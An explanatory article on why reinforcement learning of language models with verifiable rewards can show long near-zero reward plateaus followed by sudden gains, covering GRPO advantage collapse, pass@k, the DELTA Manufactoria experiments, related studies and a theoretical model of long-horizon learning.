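# Grokking-like plateaus in reinforcement learning of language models, and whether stopping during one forfeits later capability

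## What is a plateau in reinforcement learning, and why is it compared to grokking?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. On most tasks the average score, or reward, climbs from the start and then levels off, but on tasks that the model almost never solves at first, reward in some runs stays close to zero for hundreds of updates and then rises abruptly, in some cases to near-perfect. The flat stretch is a near-zero plateau, and the point where reward leaves it is the take-off.

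Some researchers call this pattern grokking, after an effect first seen in small networks learning arithmetic tables. In those experiments, stopping training at the usual point would have missed the networks' later improvement on examples they hadn't been trained on. Whether the same is true of language models in reinforcement learning depends on how similar the two cases are.

### Training on answers that a program can check

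The runs in question use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for training language models after pretraining. Until then, the reward usually came from a second model trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces that second model with a fixed program that compares the final answer to a math problem with the known one, or runs generated code on test cases.

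In each training step, the model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each problem in a batch. The rollouts for the same problem form a group. The program grades every rollout, and the algorithm then raises the probability of those that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. Training never shows the model a correct solution, so the algorithm has none to reinforce unless the model produces one itself.

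"Better than expected" needs a baseline. Older algorithms trained a second network to predict the reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, dispenses with that network and uses the group's own average. Each rollout receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

In a group of 16 rollouts where one is right (reward 1) and fifteen are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 1/16. The successful rollout is 15/16 above the mean, and each failure is 1/16 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.24, gives advantages of about 3.87 and −0.26. The update therefore pushes the model strongly towards the one success and slightly away from each failure.

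If all sixteen answers in a group are wrong, the mean reward is 0, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is 0. The group then contributes nothing to the update, and a near miss is treated the same as gibberish. The advantages are also 0 when all sixteen answers are right. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls both cases advantage collapse, and finds them common even on problems of medium difficulty. In mathematics training with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, collapse was complete in 28 to 45 percent of training batches, and the usual loss and accuracy curves showed no sign of it.

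On hard problems, most groups of rollouts are all wrong. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the probability that all g rollouts in a group are wrong as (1 − p)^g, where each rollout succeeds independently with probability p. With groups of 16, about 85 percent are all wrong at a success rate of 1 percent, and over 98 percent at 0.1 percent.

However, a batch contains many groups, so some rollouts can succeed even when the success rate is near zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which reports several long plateaus, used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts per step. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, that gives a little under one success per step on average. At 0.01 percent, it gives one about every thirteen steps. On a chart whose axis runs from 0 to 1, both rates look like a flat line at the bottom.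 A rate of exactly zero looks the same, but the model then can't learn anything from the reward.

### Pass@k and two ways of scoring a program

Researchers usually measure how far a task is beyond a model's reach with pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with success rate p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem with a pass@1 of 1 percent therefore has a pass@128 of about 72 percent.

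Pass@k has to be estimated because p is unknown. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that using the observed success rate as p in the formula gives too low a figure on average. The paper instead draws n samples, counts the correct ones, and calculates the chance that k of the n samples, chosen without replacement, are all failures. Subtracting that chance from one gives the estimate. With one success in 16 samples, this method gives a pass@8 of 50 percent, while the original formula gives 40 percent.

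Sun and colleagues write "pass@K = 0" for tasks that a model fails even with a large number of attempts, such as 128. Because this is based on a sample, 128 failures on one problem are still compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent. If the model fails every attempt on a whole test set, the upper bound on its average success rate is much lower, but still above zero.

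For coding tasks, the developer can also choose between a full-pass reward, which is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and a per-test reward, which is the fraction of tests passed. A program that passes seven of ten tests scores 0 under the first and 0.7 under the second. The choice determines whether a group with no fully correct program contributes to the update. If fifteen programs pass three tests and one passes seven, the full-pass rewards are all 0, so the advantages are too, and the group contributes nothing. The per-test rewards average 0.325, and the better program scores 0.375 above that average, so the update favors passing more tests. This may or may not lead to a program that passes all of them.

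### Grokking in supervised training

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network that underlies language models, to fill in tables of binary operations. Their best-known example was division modulo 97. The network was trained on half of the equations, with each number shown as an abstract symbol, and had to supply the answers for the other half. The training was supervised, meaning that every training example came with its correct answer.

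Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half showed very little sign of improvement until about 100,000 steps, and came close to perfect only near a million. The network had in effect memorised its half of the table long before it found a solution that worked on the rest, so someone who stopped training at step 10,000 would have kept only the memorised answers.

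The delay depended on how much of the table the network was trained on. For one operation, with 25 to 30 percent of the table available for training, removing a further 1 percent of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 percent. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose closer together. On some operations the network never generalised within the training budget, even with 95 percent of the table to learn from, so a long wait did not guarantee a jump in accuracy.

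Zhao (2026) defines grokking in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. A run groks if it reaches near-perfect training accuracy and only much later reaches near-perfect test accuracy. The ratio of the two times is the grokking delay, roughly 1,000 in the division example. Zhao warns against using the term for every late improvement in a curve.

By that definition, the near-zero plateau in RLVR is not grokking, because the training reward itself stays flat. The model has not solved its training problems, so it has no memorised solution to replace with a general one, and no gap between training and test performance to close. The two cases share the shape of their curves, a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. Sun and colleagues describe grokking in supervised learning in the standard way, as memorisation followed by sudden generalisation, and then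 apply the word to reinforcement learning because of the sudden rise. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) uses the more guarded phrase "similar plateau-to-jump dynamics".

Even within supervised learning, similarly shaped learning curves are weak evidence of a common cause. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a simple model in which one faint feature determines the label exactly and hundreds of others are pure noise. Training quickly fits the examples through chance correlations with the noise, but the weight on the faint feature grows slowly, and test accuracy doesn't rise until it has grown. Changing the strength of the feature, the starting weights, the amount of data or the weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights during training) can produce similar curves for different reasons. Weight decay,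 which many accounts of grokking treat as central, is not necessary for grokking in this model. These results are theorems about a toy model, supported by simulations of the same model, but they are enough to show that the shape of a curve does not identify the mechanism behind it.

One reinforcement learning result more closely resembles the original form of grokking. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran RLVR on a single mathematics problem, copied until it filled the batch. Training accuracy saturated before step 100, but average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks kept rising, by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with one choice of problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with another. Wang and colleagues decline to call this grokking because, when they removed parts of the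 training objective in turn, they found that the gains came mainly from the reward-driven part and not from regularisation such as weight decay. The rise was also gradual. They did not see the effect with about 1,200 training problems instead of one.

### Flat curves in a training log

A near-zero plateau is easy to confuse with other flat lines, and the average reward alone often can't separate them. It is more useful to count how many groups of rollouts are all wrong and how many are all right. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) logs the share of problems on which every rollout fails and finds that it tracks relative performance closely across checkpoints, or saved copies of the model (a correlation of −0.86). Some of that correlation is almost guaranteed, since a better model fails every rollout on fewer problems, but the share is easy to record and helps show whether a run has too many all-wrong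 groups or too many all-right ones.

On a near-zero plateau, almost every group contains only wrong answers, so most of the batch contributes no gradient, and the only reward comes from isolated successes. While the plateau lasts, the run looks exactly like one that will never learn or one with a bug. In one of the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the full-pass rate was still zero when training ended. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide to failed training runs, advises checking two things when reward is zero: the variance within groups and the extractor, which is the code that finds the answer in the model's output. Waiting will not help if the extractor misreads correct answers.

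A saturation plateau comes after a gain. In the simplest case, reward is high and every answer in most groups is correct, so the gradient shrinks because there is little left to correct. Reward can also level off partway. If a model always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest, average reward stays at 0.5 and every advantage is zero. The type of plateau can also depend on which reward is plotted. When Sun and colleagues trained on the per-test reward alone, that reward reached a saturation plateau after about 100 steps, but fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test, so the same run was on a near-zero plateau when measured by full passes.

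When a run collapses, its reward falls, though the reward curve may be flat again afterwards. (Advantage collapse is different and concerns a single group.) In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) count a run as collapsed when reward drops below half its value within 50 steps and stays there for at least 10. In their examples, this happened between about step 160 and step 600, together with a sharp rise in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. To test the link, they blocked the updates that would raise entropy, which kept all four of their test settings stable. Additionally blocking the updates that would lower entropy made runs collapse sooner than the untouched runs did. Because they chose configurations that were known to collapse, the experiment gives evidence about what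 causes collapse but not about how often it happens.

Plotting entropy alongside reward is therefore useful, especially once a run has levelled off. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes runs on multi-step tasks such as web shopping in which reward plateaued, entropy then rose, and reward stagnated or fell. Training past a plateau can thus lose earlier gains, whereas the comparison to grokking suggests the opposite risk, that of stopping too early.

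### Two claims

Comparing the near-zero plateau to grokking implies two claims. The first is that the model is combining simpler skills into a new one during the plateau, and that reward stays flat because a partly assembled skill earns none. Studies of supervised grokking did find structure forming inside the network before test accuracy improved, but the same may not be true when a reward curve is flat. The second claim is that ending a run during the plateau loses the gain that would have followed.

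Either claim could be true without the other. A plateau might end because the model happened to sample a successful rollout, without having developed any skill beforehand, and stopping earlier would still have lost the gain. Or a partly learned skill might survive in the last checkpoint, so that training could resume later with little loss. To test whether skills are developing, researchers need to look inside the model or measure its command of the simpler skills while reward is still flat. Testing whether stopping forfeits the gain requires comparing a run that ended on the plateau with the same run continued.

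## Where has a long plateau been followed by a sudden gain?

Most of the direct evidence comes from one paper that Sun and colleagues released in September 2025. It introduces DELTA, a collection of computer-generated programming problems, and describes training runs in which the share of correct programs stayed near zero for hundreds of steps and then rose steeply. In other runs, that rise never came. Other groups have reported related cases, but no outside group appears to have published a replication.

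DELTA sorts its problems into families. Every problem in a family comes from one template and needs the same technique, so a model that learns the technique can solve nearly all of them at once. In a mixed collection of mathematics or coding problems, different problems would become solvable at different times. Sun and colleagues argue that averages over such collections obscure the results on the hardest problems, where they expect plateaus and jumps.

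### The Manufactoria puzzles

The main experiments use Manufactoria, a computer game from 2010 in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape, a string of colours such as BRRR (blue, red, red, red). The factory must accept or reject each robot according to a rule, and in some puzzles must also change its tape.

Sun and colleagues replaced the game's two-dimensional board with a text language they designed, in which a program is a list of connected nodes. A puller node removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot to a node that depends on that colour. A painter node adds a colour at the back. The factory accepts a robot that reaches the end node and rejects one that hits a dead end or circles forever. In a blog post, Sun, Cao and colleagues compare the language to a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) that can read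 only at the left end of its tape and write only at the right.

Solutions to the original game survive only as images on old websites, and both the language and the puzzles are new, so no model can have learned them in pretraining. Every prompt contains a full description of the language and a short example program, so the model doesn't have to guess the rules.

Most of the runs use HAS, a family of 742 training problems and 100 test problems. Each problem requires a factory that accepts a robot only if the robot's tape contains a given unbroken sequence of colours. The model is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Its pass@128 on HAS was 0 percent before training.

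One of the model's failed attempts, at detecting BRRR, was based on the right technique, a finite-state machine, which is a program whose current node records how much of the pattern has matched so far. But the code left out the keyword that marks a node as a puller, and it rejected the robot at the first colour that didn't fit. So even with the syntax repaired, the factory would have rejected RBRRR, which contains BRRR.

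After training, the model wrote the keywords correctly and sent the robot back to an earlier node after a mismatch. For instance, if a blue appears after BRR, the robot returns to the node for a single matched blue, since that blue may begin a new match. In this example, at least, the model had the general plan before training, and it learned the syntax and one missing piece of logic during training.

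### Three ways of training on HAS

Sun and colleagues trained the model on HAS in three ways, each with 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. They used a low learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁷) and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

With only the full-pass reward, the run stagnated because no rollout passed every test. With only the per-test reward, it plateaued with almost no full passes. A factory can earn partial credit on an accept-or-reject task without any pattern matching, because one that rejects every robot still passes each test where rejection is correct.

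In the successful method, the model trained on the per-test reward as a warm-up and then switched to the full-pass reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1 percent of its programs passed every test. That share then rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent.

If the full-pass stage started from about the rate in the per-test run, below 0.01 percent, the model's rate could have risen a hundredfold and still been below 1 percent. The model would then have been writing seven or eight correct programs in every step, with no visible change in the curve.

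The plateau also took a lot of compute. Over 450 steps, the model made about 346,000 attempts, and each training problem came up about 29 times. Sun and colleagues report that training took roughly three days per 1,000 steps on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so the plateau lasted about 32 hours.

The comparison is controlled, since the three methods differed only in their reward, but each method was run only once. The estimates of how long the plateau lasted and how suddenly it ended come from a single curve.

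### Other tasks and a larger model

Another part of DELTA asks for a Python function that predicts where a bouncing ball will be at a given time. The ball and its container are both polygons, either may rotate, and collisions lose no energy. Sun and colleagues check the function's answers against a physics engine's. The training set had 1,000 basic problems from each of six families: rotating balls, rotating containers, moving containers, gravity, several containers, and several balls. Qwen3-4B-Instruct could already solve some of these, so the run used the full-pass reward with no warm-up. Reward stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to about 0.7.

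At 48 problems per step, 200 steps cover 9,600 problems, so the model had trained on each of the 6,000 problems fewer than two times on average when reward jumped. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the gain. The HAS run might suggest that a take-off requires dozens of passes over the same problems, but this run shows that it doesn't.

The same model showed a long plateau and then a surge on REGEX, another Manufactoria family, in which the tape must match a pattern such as (RBR)+(B)?, meaning one or more copies of RBR with an optional B at the end. Reward stayed high for a while, but the run collapsed as training continued. Sun and colleagues take this as a reason to stabilise training or to stop early once the solution has consolidated. Their advice applies after the gain, so it doesn't conflict with waiting through the plateau that precedes it.

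The untrained model already solved REGEX problems occasionally, but a warm-up of 100 steps on the per-test reward still made later training on full passes faster and steadier. A run that used the full-pass reward throughout improved slowly and sometimes got worse.

Nemotron-14B, a larger model from Nvidia, also had a long plateau on HAS, followed by an abrupt rise and a period of high reward.

### Runs that never took off

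A PREPEND task is to build a factory that puts a given string, such as BR, at the front of the tape. Since a painter can write only at the back, the factory has to move everything else behind the new string. One way is to paint a yellow marker at the back, paint BR behind it, and then take colours from the front one by one and repaint them at the back until the marker comes up. A HAS factory needs only pullers. Sun and colleagues tested four well-known models on Manufactoria without further training, and only GPT-5 had much success on families at PREPEND's level of difficulty.

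Qwen3-4B-Instruct didn't learn PREPEND even with the per-test reward. Partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the full-pass rate stayed at zero to the end. Sun and colleagues conclude that a warm-up works only if the family is within the model's capacity.

This failure would have been hard to distinguish on a chart from the start of the HAS success, which had almost no full passes at the same stage of training.

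The other failure came from an attempt to replace the warm-up with a curriculum, a sequence of easier families leading up to HAS. The model first trained on 350 problems from the three easiest families, where the task is to check whether the tape starts with a given string (START), check whether it equals one (EXACT), or add one to the end (APPEND). It then trained on either 560 problems from REGEX or 535 from COMPR, an intermediate family that treats the tape as a binary number and involves checking, for example, whether it is at least 13. The model mastered HAS almost completely after training on REGEX, but its pass rate stayed low after COMPR.

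REGEX and COMPR had been about equally hard for the four well-known models, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the similarity between tasks matters, since REGEX and HAS both involve matching patterns, whereas COMPR is about the value of a number. This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result, and it rests on one run with each family.

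### Attempts to shorten the plateau

Sun and colleagues tried two ways of bringing the take-off on HAS forward. Both worked, at a cost.

With experience replay, the training program saves correct answers. When the same problem comes up again, it includes as many as three of the most recent ones in the new group, so the group contains successes even if every new rollout fails. Reward took off earlier than in the ordinary run but then rose more slowly. Sun and colleagues think it rose more slowly probably because the saved answers came from older versions of the model and no longer matched what the current version would write. The earlier take-off is further evidence that the model wrote some correct programs during the plateau, since otherwise there would have been nothing to save.

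The other method gave the model a chance to correct its answer. When the model finished, the training program removed the end-of-text marker, inserted feedback such as the test cases the answer had failed, and let the model continue. One round of feedback per answer also led to an earlier take-off, but it made training less stable. The model often kept its original wrong program despite the feedback. Sun and colleagues report feedback only in combination with replay, so its separate effect is unclear.

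### How far the new skills carried over

After the model's jump on the bouncing-ball problems, Sun and colleagues tested it on new problems from the same six families, including harder ones with tighter containers, more sides and faster balls. It solved 70 to 85 percent at the level it had trained on, 50 to 75 percent one level up, 15 to 50 percent two levels up, and under 10 percent at the hardest level tested.

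The model trained on each complication separately, but it solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined two of them, such as a container that both rotates and moves, or a moving container with gravity. Before training, it had solved almost none. Sun and colleagues had seen only weak transfer of this kind in OMEGA, their earlier benchmark of mathematics problems. They suggest that code is easier to combine because the model can merge parts of a simulation without inventing a new line of reasoning.

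The model still scored near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. In one such test, the ball's starting direction and the container's rotation speed are matched so that the ball moves back and forth in a perfectly repeating cycle. A program that simulated collisions correctly in general should handle many of these scenes, so the near-zero score suggests that the model's programs worked only for the kinds of motion it had trained on.

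### What one run per setting can show

The published settings for DELTA list a single random seed, and only the data, the starting model and the type of reward changed between experiments, so each training curve appears to come from one training run. The scores are averages over four evaluation runs.

A single run can easily give the wrong impression of whether a model can learn a task. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a text puzzle in which the winning move was rare, with ten runs for each setting. Most runs either learned the move in every version of the puzzle or didn't learn it at all, and near the threshold between these outcomes, two runs with the same settings could end differently. In one setting, 3 of 10 runs took off, so a researcher who had tried it once would probably have concluded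 that the model couldn't learn the task. In another, 9 of 10 took off, so a single run could have hidden the risk of failure.

Research on supervised grokking has run into the same problem. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studies a network with only 12,000 parameters, small enough to train many times. Early single-seed runs suggested three findings, including a hard limit on what the network could learn, but none held up when the experiments used multiple seeds.

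For DELTA, this casts more doubt on the comparisons than on the jump itself, which appeared with two models and on three kinds of problem and so is unlikely to be an accident of one run. However, another seed could have changed the length of the plateau, the effect of replay and the contrast between REGEX and COMPR. PREPEND might also be learnable in some runs.

The model's initial success rate is also uncertain. If it failed 128 times on each of the 100 test problems, the 95 percent upper bound on its average success rate is about 0.023 percent. At that rate, with 768 rollouts per step, the model would write a correct program every five or six steps on average.

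The run on the full-pass reward alone stagnated, so the true success rate was probably lower, or else successes were too rare to learn from. In the experiment, reinforcement learning took a model from a tiny success rate, or none, to almost complete mastery. The experiment can't establish that the rate began at exactly zero, which matters for the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only strengthens existing ones.

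### Reports from other groups

Independent cases were scarce when DELTA appeared. Berkeley RDI's *Awesome RLVR Reasoning Boundary*, a reading list from the research center that hosts the DELTA project, has a tag for work in which a model learned to solve tasks where its pass@k had been zero. In December 2025 only two entries had that tag. One was DELTA and the other was by Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*

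Prakash and Buvanesh used a path-finding task in which the model is given a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and has to find the route from the center to the tip of one arm. With ten arms of ten nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced a correct route. Four training methods left its success rate at zero, including two that ran for about five times as long as the others.

DELTA's warm-up may have succeeded where those two methods failed because its per-test reward doesn't depend on any program being fully correct. Both methods score intermediate steps as well as final answers, but VinePPO, one of the two, scores a step by how much it raises the chance that the model will reach the right answer. If the model never reaches it, every step scores zero.

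The other step-scoring method can use a stronger model to judge whether a step helps. Prakash and Buvanesh tried this with a judge that solved about 65 percent of the ten-arm graphs, and about half of the steps received a non-zero score. Even with this frequent partial credit, the model in training failed, and many of its answers degenerated into repeated characters.

Prakash and Buvanesh did succeed when they made half of the training problems easier. After they mixed in graphs with five arms of five nodes, the model eventually learned to solve the ten-arm graphs as well. Graphs with only two arms, or with arms only two nodes long, didn't help. With those, the model learned the easy half of the mixture, reward levelled off at about 0.5, and the hard half remained unsolved. As with REGEX and COMPR, it mattered which easier problems came first. Including all the easier types together also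 worked, so a developer doesn't have to pick the right one.

This is an independent case of a model going from no successes to many, but the gain did not come from continuing to train through a plateau. When the model trained on the hard graphs alone, its success rate stayed at zero throughout the runs. The stronger model used as a judge had trained only on the five-arm graphs, yet it solved most of the ten-arm ones. Much of the gain could therefore have come from skills learned on easier problems, without any successes on the hard ones.

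ProRL, also on the Berkeley RDI list, is a 2025 project on prolonged training. Its summary reports gains even where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, but mentions no plateau or sudden jump.

Individual problems can follow the same pattern in an ordinary run, even while average reward is rising. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that hard problems often go unsolved for many steps and are then abruptly solved. Part of this abruptness may come from counting a problem as solved when at least one rollout succeeds. Suppose the success rate on one problem climbs smoothly from 0.1 to 10 percent. With groups of 16 rollouts, the chance of at least one success per group rises from under 2 percent to over 80 percent. The log would show a long series of failed groups and then a solved one, even though the model improved gradually.

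*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* also describes a plateau followed by a jump, but as a theorem about a simplified model. Its example from real language models is the DELTA study, so the paper doesn't count as a separate observation.

Plateaus that lead nowhere are probably more common than these papers suggest, because researchers have less reason to publish them. Verma makes this point about the field in general, describing the published record as the small fraction of runs that worked. Verma's guide describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in entire software repositories. After several rounds of changes, the training was stable but the model still wasn't learning, so Verma switched to having it learn from a stronger model.

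## Why can reward stay flat and then rise quickly?

Suppose a problem takes 35 steps, and the final answer is right only if every step is. If each step succeeds with probability 0.80, the answer is right about 0.04 percent of the time. That rises to 2.5 percent at 0.90 per step, 17 percent at 0.95, and 70 percent at 0.99. Reward therefore stays nearly flat while per-step accuracy improves from 0.80 to 0.90, then rises quickly as it improves from 0.90 to 0.99.

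Steady progress on individual steps can therefore produce a plateau in reward followed by a jump. If per-step success rose at a constant pace from 0.50 to 1, reward would stay below 1 percent for the first three quarters of the time, then rise to 100 percent in the last quarter. The effect depends on the horizon, the number of steps that must all be right. With a horizon of 5, reward would start at 3 percent and climb visibly from the start.

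*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how many steps a model can complete at a given success rate. If each step succeeds with probability p, a model completes t steps with probability p^t, so its success rate falls to s after about ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps. A model that is right 90 percent of the time per step has an even chance of completing 6 or 7 steps, while one that is right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69.

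The formula p^L assumes that steps fail independently, that p stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, in which the model looks up words in a supplied dictionary and keeps a running total of their values. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first. Accuracy per turn declined as the task went on, and it declined further when the experimenters planted errors in the earlier turns. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by past errors in this way. So p^L explains the general shape of the curve, but it poorly predicts when a particular model's reward will start to rise quickly.

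### Is the jump only an effect of scoring?

If accuracy on individual steps improves smoothly, the jump in reward may come from a score that gives no credit for 34 correct steps out of 35, rather than from a sudden change in the model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that appeared only above a certain model size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made the scoring argument about such jumps between small and large models.

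Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they counted how many characters of the answer would have to change to make it correct, the same outputs improved smoothly. On larger test sets, small models that had seemed to score zero performed above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

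The choice of measure explains some jumps, but not all. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* already included three tasks where the jump remained under measures that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that a smooth measure can also mislead, because the probability a model gives to the correct option may rise without the model getting better at telling it from the wrong ones. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models trained on addition from different random seeds fell into two clusters, which remained under a continuous error measure. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure accounts for some reported cases, while other sharp transitions appear in continuous measures and inside the network during a single training run.

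RLVR differs from all these cases because its all-or-nothing score is also the training signal, so learning slows when the score is almost always zero. Schaeffer and colleagues only rescored existing outputs, which left the models unchanged. Plotting a smoother measure of the same RLVR run might also reveal gradual progress during the plateau, and to that extent the objection holds. But training on a smoother reward produces different updates and possibly a different model, as the DELTA runs on the per-test reward showed.

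This slowing can also occur when the horizon is short. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives an equation for the success rate ρ on a problem. When training weights problems equally regardless of their success rates, ρ grows at a rate proportional to ρ(1 − ρ). Growth is slow near 0, where there are few successes to reinforce, and near 1, where few failures are left. The resulting curve is S-shaped, and rising from 0.01 to 1 percent takes about as long as rising from 1 to 50 percent.

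That equation leaves out the wait for a first success. When successes are rare, the number of rollouts needed for one useful signal grows as 1/ρ, so raising the success rate from 0.01 to 1 percent takes nearly a hundred times as long, measured in rollouts, as raising it from 1 to 50 percent. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for a model that chooses between two responses. Without hints, the expected time to reach a given success rate grows at least in proportion to 1/p₀, where p₀ is the initial success rate.

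### A model in which only attention learns

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, which Huang, Wen and colleagues released in February 2026 and revised in June, combines the long horizon with reward-driven training. The task is simple enough for proofs, and requires a model to track a state through a list of changes. For example, a twenty-sided die can sit in the same outline in 60 different positions. The problem gives a starting position and a list of L turns, and the answer is the final position. In general there are d positions and d possible turns, and the theorems describe what happens as d becomes very large.

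The order of the turns matters. Huang and colleagues also assume that a wrong sequence of turns almost never leads to the right final position, so a correct answer is usually evidence that the steps were correct.

The network is a single-layer transformer. Its feed-forward network takes the current position and one turn, and computes the next position. Huang and colleagues assume that pretraining has made it almost perfect at this, and they freeze it, so training changes only the attention. The attention has to pick the right turn from the list at each step. Every turn and every step of the solution has a label, but at the start the model has no information about which labels belong together. It therefore spreads its attention evenly over the list, and the feed-forward network receives a blend of all the turns.

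The model produces a position after each turn, but only the last one determines the reward, which is 1 if that position is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm is REINFORCE, a simpler predecessor of GRPO that does not compare rollouts within a group.

Because the task is symmetrical, almost everything the model learns comes down to one number, q, which measures how strongly a step's label matches the label of its turn. The share of attention on the right turn is approximately

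e^q ÷ (e^q + L − 1)

At q = 0, the right turn gets 1/L of the attention in a list of L turns. At q = 3, it gets 83 percent in a list of 5 but only 37 percent in a list of 35, because each of the other 34 turns also gets a little. At q = 5, it gets 97 and 81 percent. The same skill therefore works for problems of every length, but longer problems need a larger q to put the same share of attention on the right turn.

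### What the gradient depends on

The gradient is the push that an update gives to q. Huang and colleagues show that, once the right turn stands out clearly enough from the others, the push from problems of length L is

gradient ∝ D^L × (1 − D)

Here D is the per-step margin, the probability of the correct next position minus the probability of any one unrelated position. When d is large, this is close to the per-step success rate. The factor D^L is roughly the chance that the whole chain is right, and it keeps the gradient tiny while successes are rare. The factor 1 − D is the room left for improvement, and it shrinks the gradient again as the model approaches perfection. For a horizon of 35, the formula gives these values:

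| Per-step margin D | Whole chain right | Gradient, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0004% | 0.01% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 2.5% | 24% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 80% |
| 0.97 | 34% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 70% | 68% |
| 0.999 | 97% | 9% |

The gradient is largest at D = L/(L + 1), when the model solves about 37 percent of the problems. Before that point, each gain in D increases the gradient, so progress speeds up.

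The plateau is therefore longer than the per-step arithmetic alone suggests. If D rose at a constant rate from 0.80, reward would take about two thirds as long to reach 1 percent as it would then take to rise from 1 to 70 percent. When the gradient determines how fast D rises, reaching 1 percent takes more than four times as long as the later rise.

The proof has to account for the possibility that mistakes at different steps cancel out and still give the correct final position. Huang and colleagues treat each step as a probability distribution over turns. If L such distributions are combined directly, the number of terms grows exponentially with L. A version of the Fourier transform for groups (sets of operations such as rotations) replaces these terms with a product of L factors. D^L comes from the largest term in that product, which corresponds to taking the right turn every time.

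### Long problems alone and in a mixture

The length of problem within the model's reach at the start of training depends on a constant, C_B, which reflects how strongly the frozen network responds to a turn it recognises. Roughly, the model starts to get a step right when the correct turn receives more than 1/C_B of the attention. Since attention starts at 1/L, problems of up to C_B steps are within reach immediately. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning learns to solve these problems from the final reward alone.

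Training on longer problems starts in a flat region. For any horizon above 2C_B, as long as the matching scores stay at or below 0.01, reward is about 1/d, the same as guessing, and the gradient is at most about

(1/L_max) × d^(−Ω(L))

where L_max is the longest problem allowed. The symbol Ω(L) stands for an exponent that grows at least in proportion to L, so the gradient shrinks exponentially as problems get longer.

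The model occasionally earns reward in this region, but mostly through lucky guesses that follow wrong steps, and reinforcing these teaches it almost nothing. Supervised training avoids this problem by correcting the model after every step. The same network can then learn problems well beyond the critical length, which shows that the obstacle is the sparse reward, not the network's capacity.

Developers train on problems of mixed difficulty. The theory represents this mix as a series of problem lengths, each about R times the one before, that appear equally often in training. A length becomes visible when its reward reaches 0.01 and is mastered when its reward reaches 0.99.

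When the gaps are wide (formally, when R grows with d), the wait between mastering one length and seeing any reward on the next is

Θ̃(L_max/η) × d^(C_B − 1)

where η is the learning rate and Θ̃ means "equal up to constants and logarithms". Once the next length is visible, the model masters it within about (L_max/η) × L_next updates, where L_next is the new length. Since L_next is smaller than d and C_B is a large constant, the rise is far shorter than the plateau.

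When the gaps are narrow (R is a constant of at least 2), the wait is at most about

(L_max/η) × d^(C_B·R/(C_B + R) − 1)

If C_B were 10, the wait would grow as d^9 with wide gaps, but no faster than about d^0.7 with R = 2 or d^1.3 with R = 3. These growth rates are for very large d, so they can't be converted into a number of training steps for a real model.

In both kinds of mixture, the theorems guarantee that the plateau ends. A run on long problems alone has no such guarantee.

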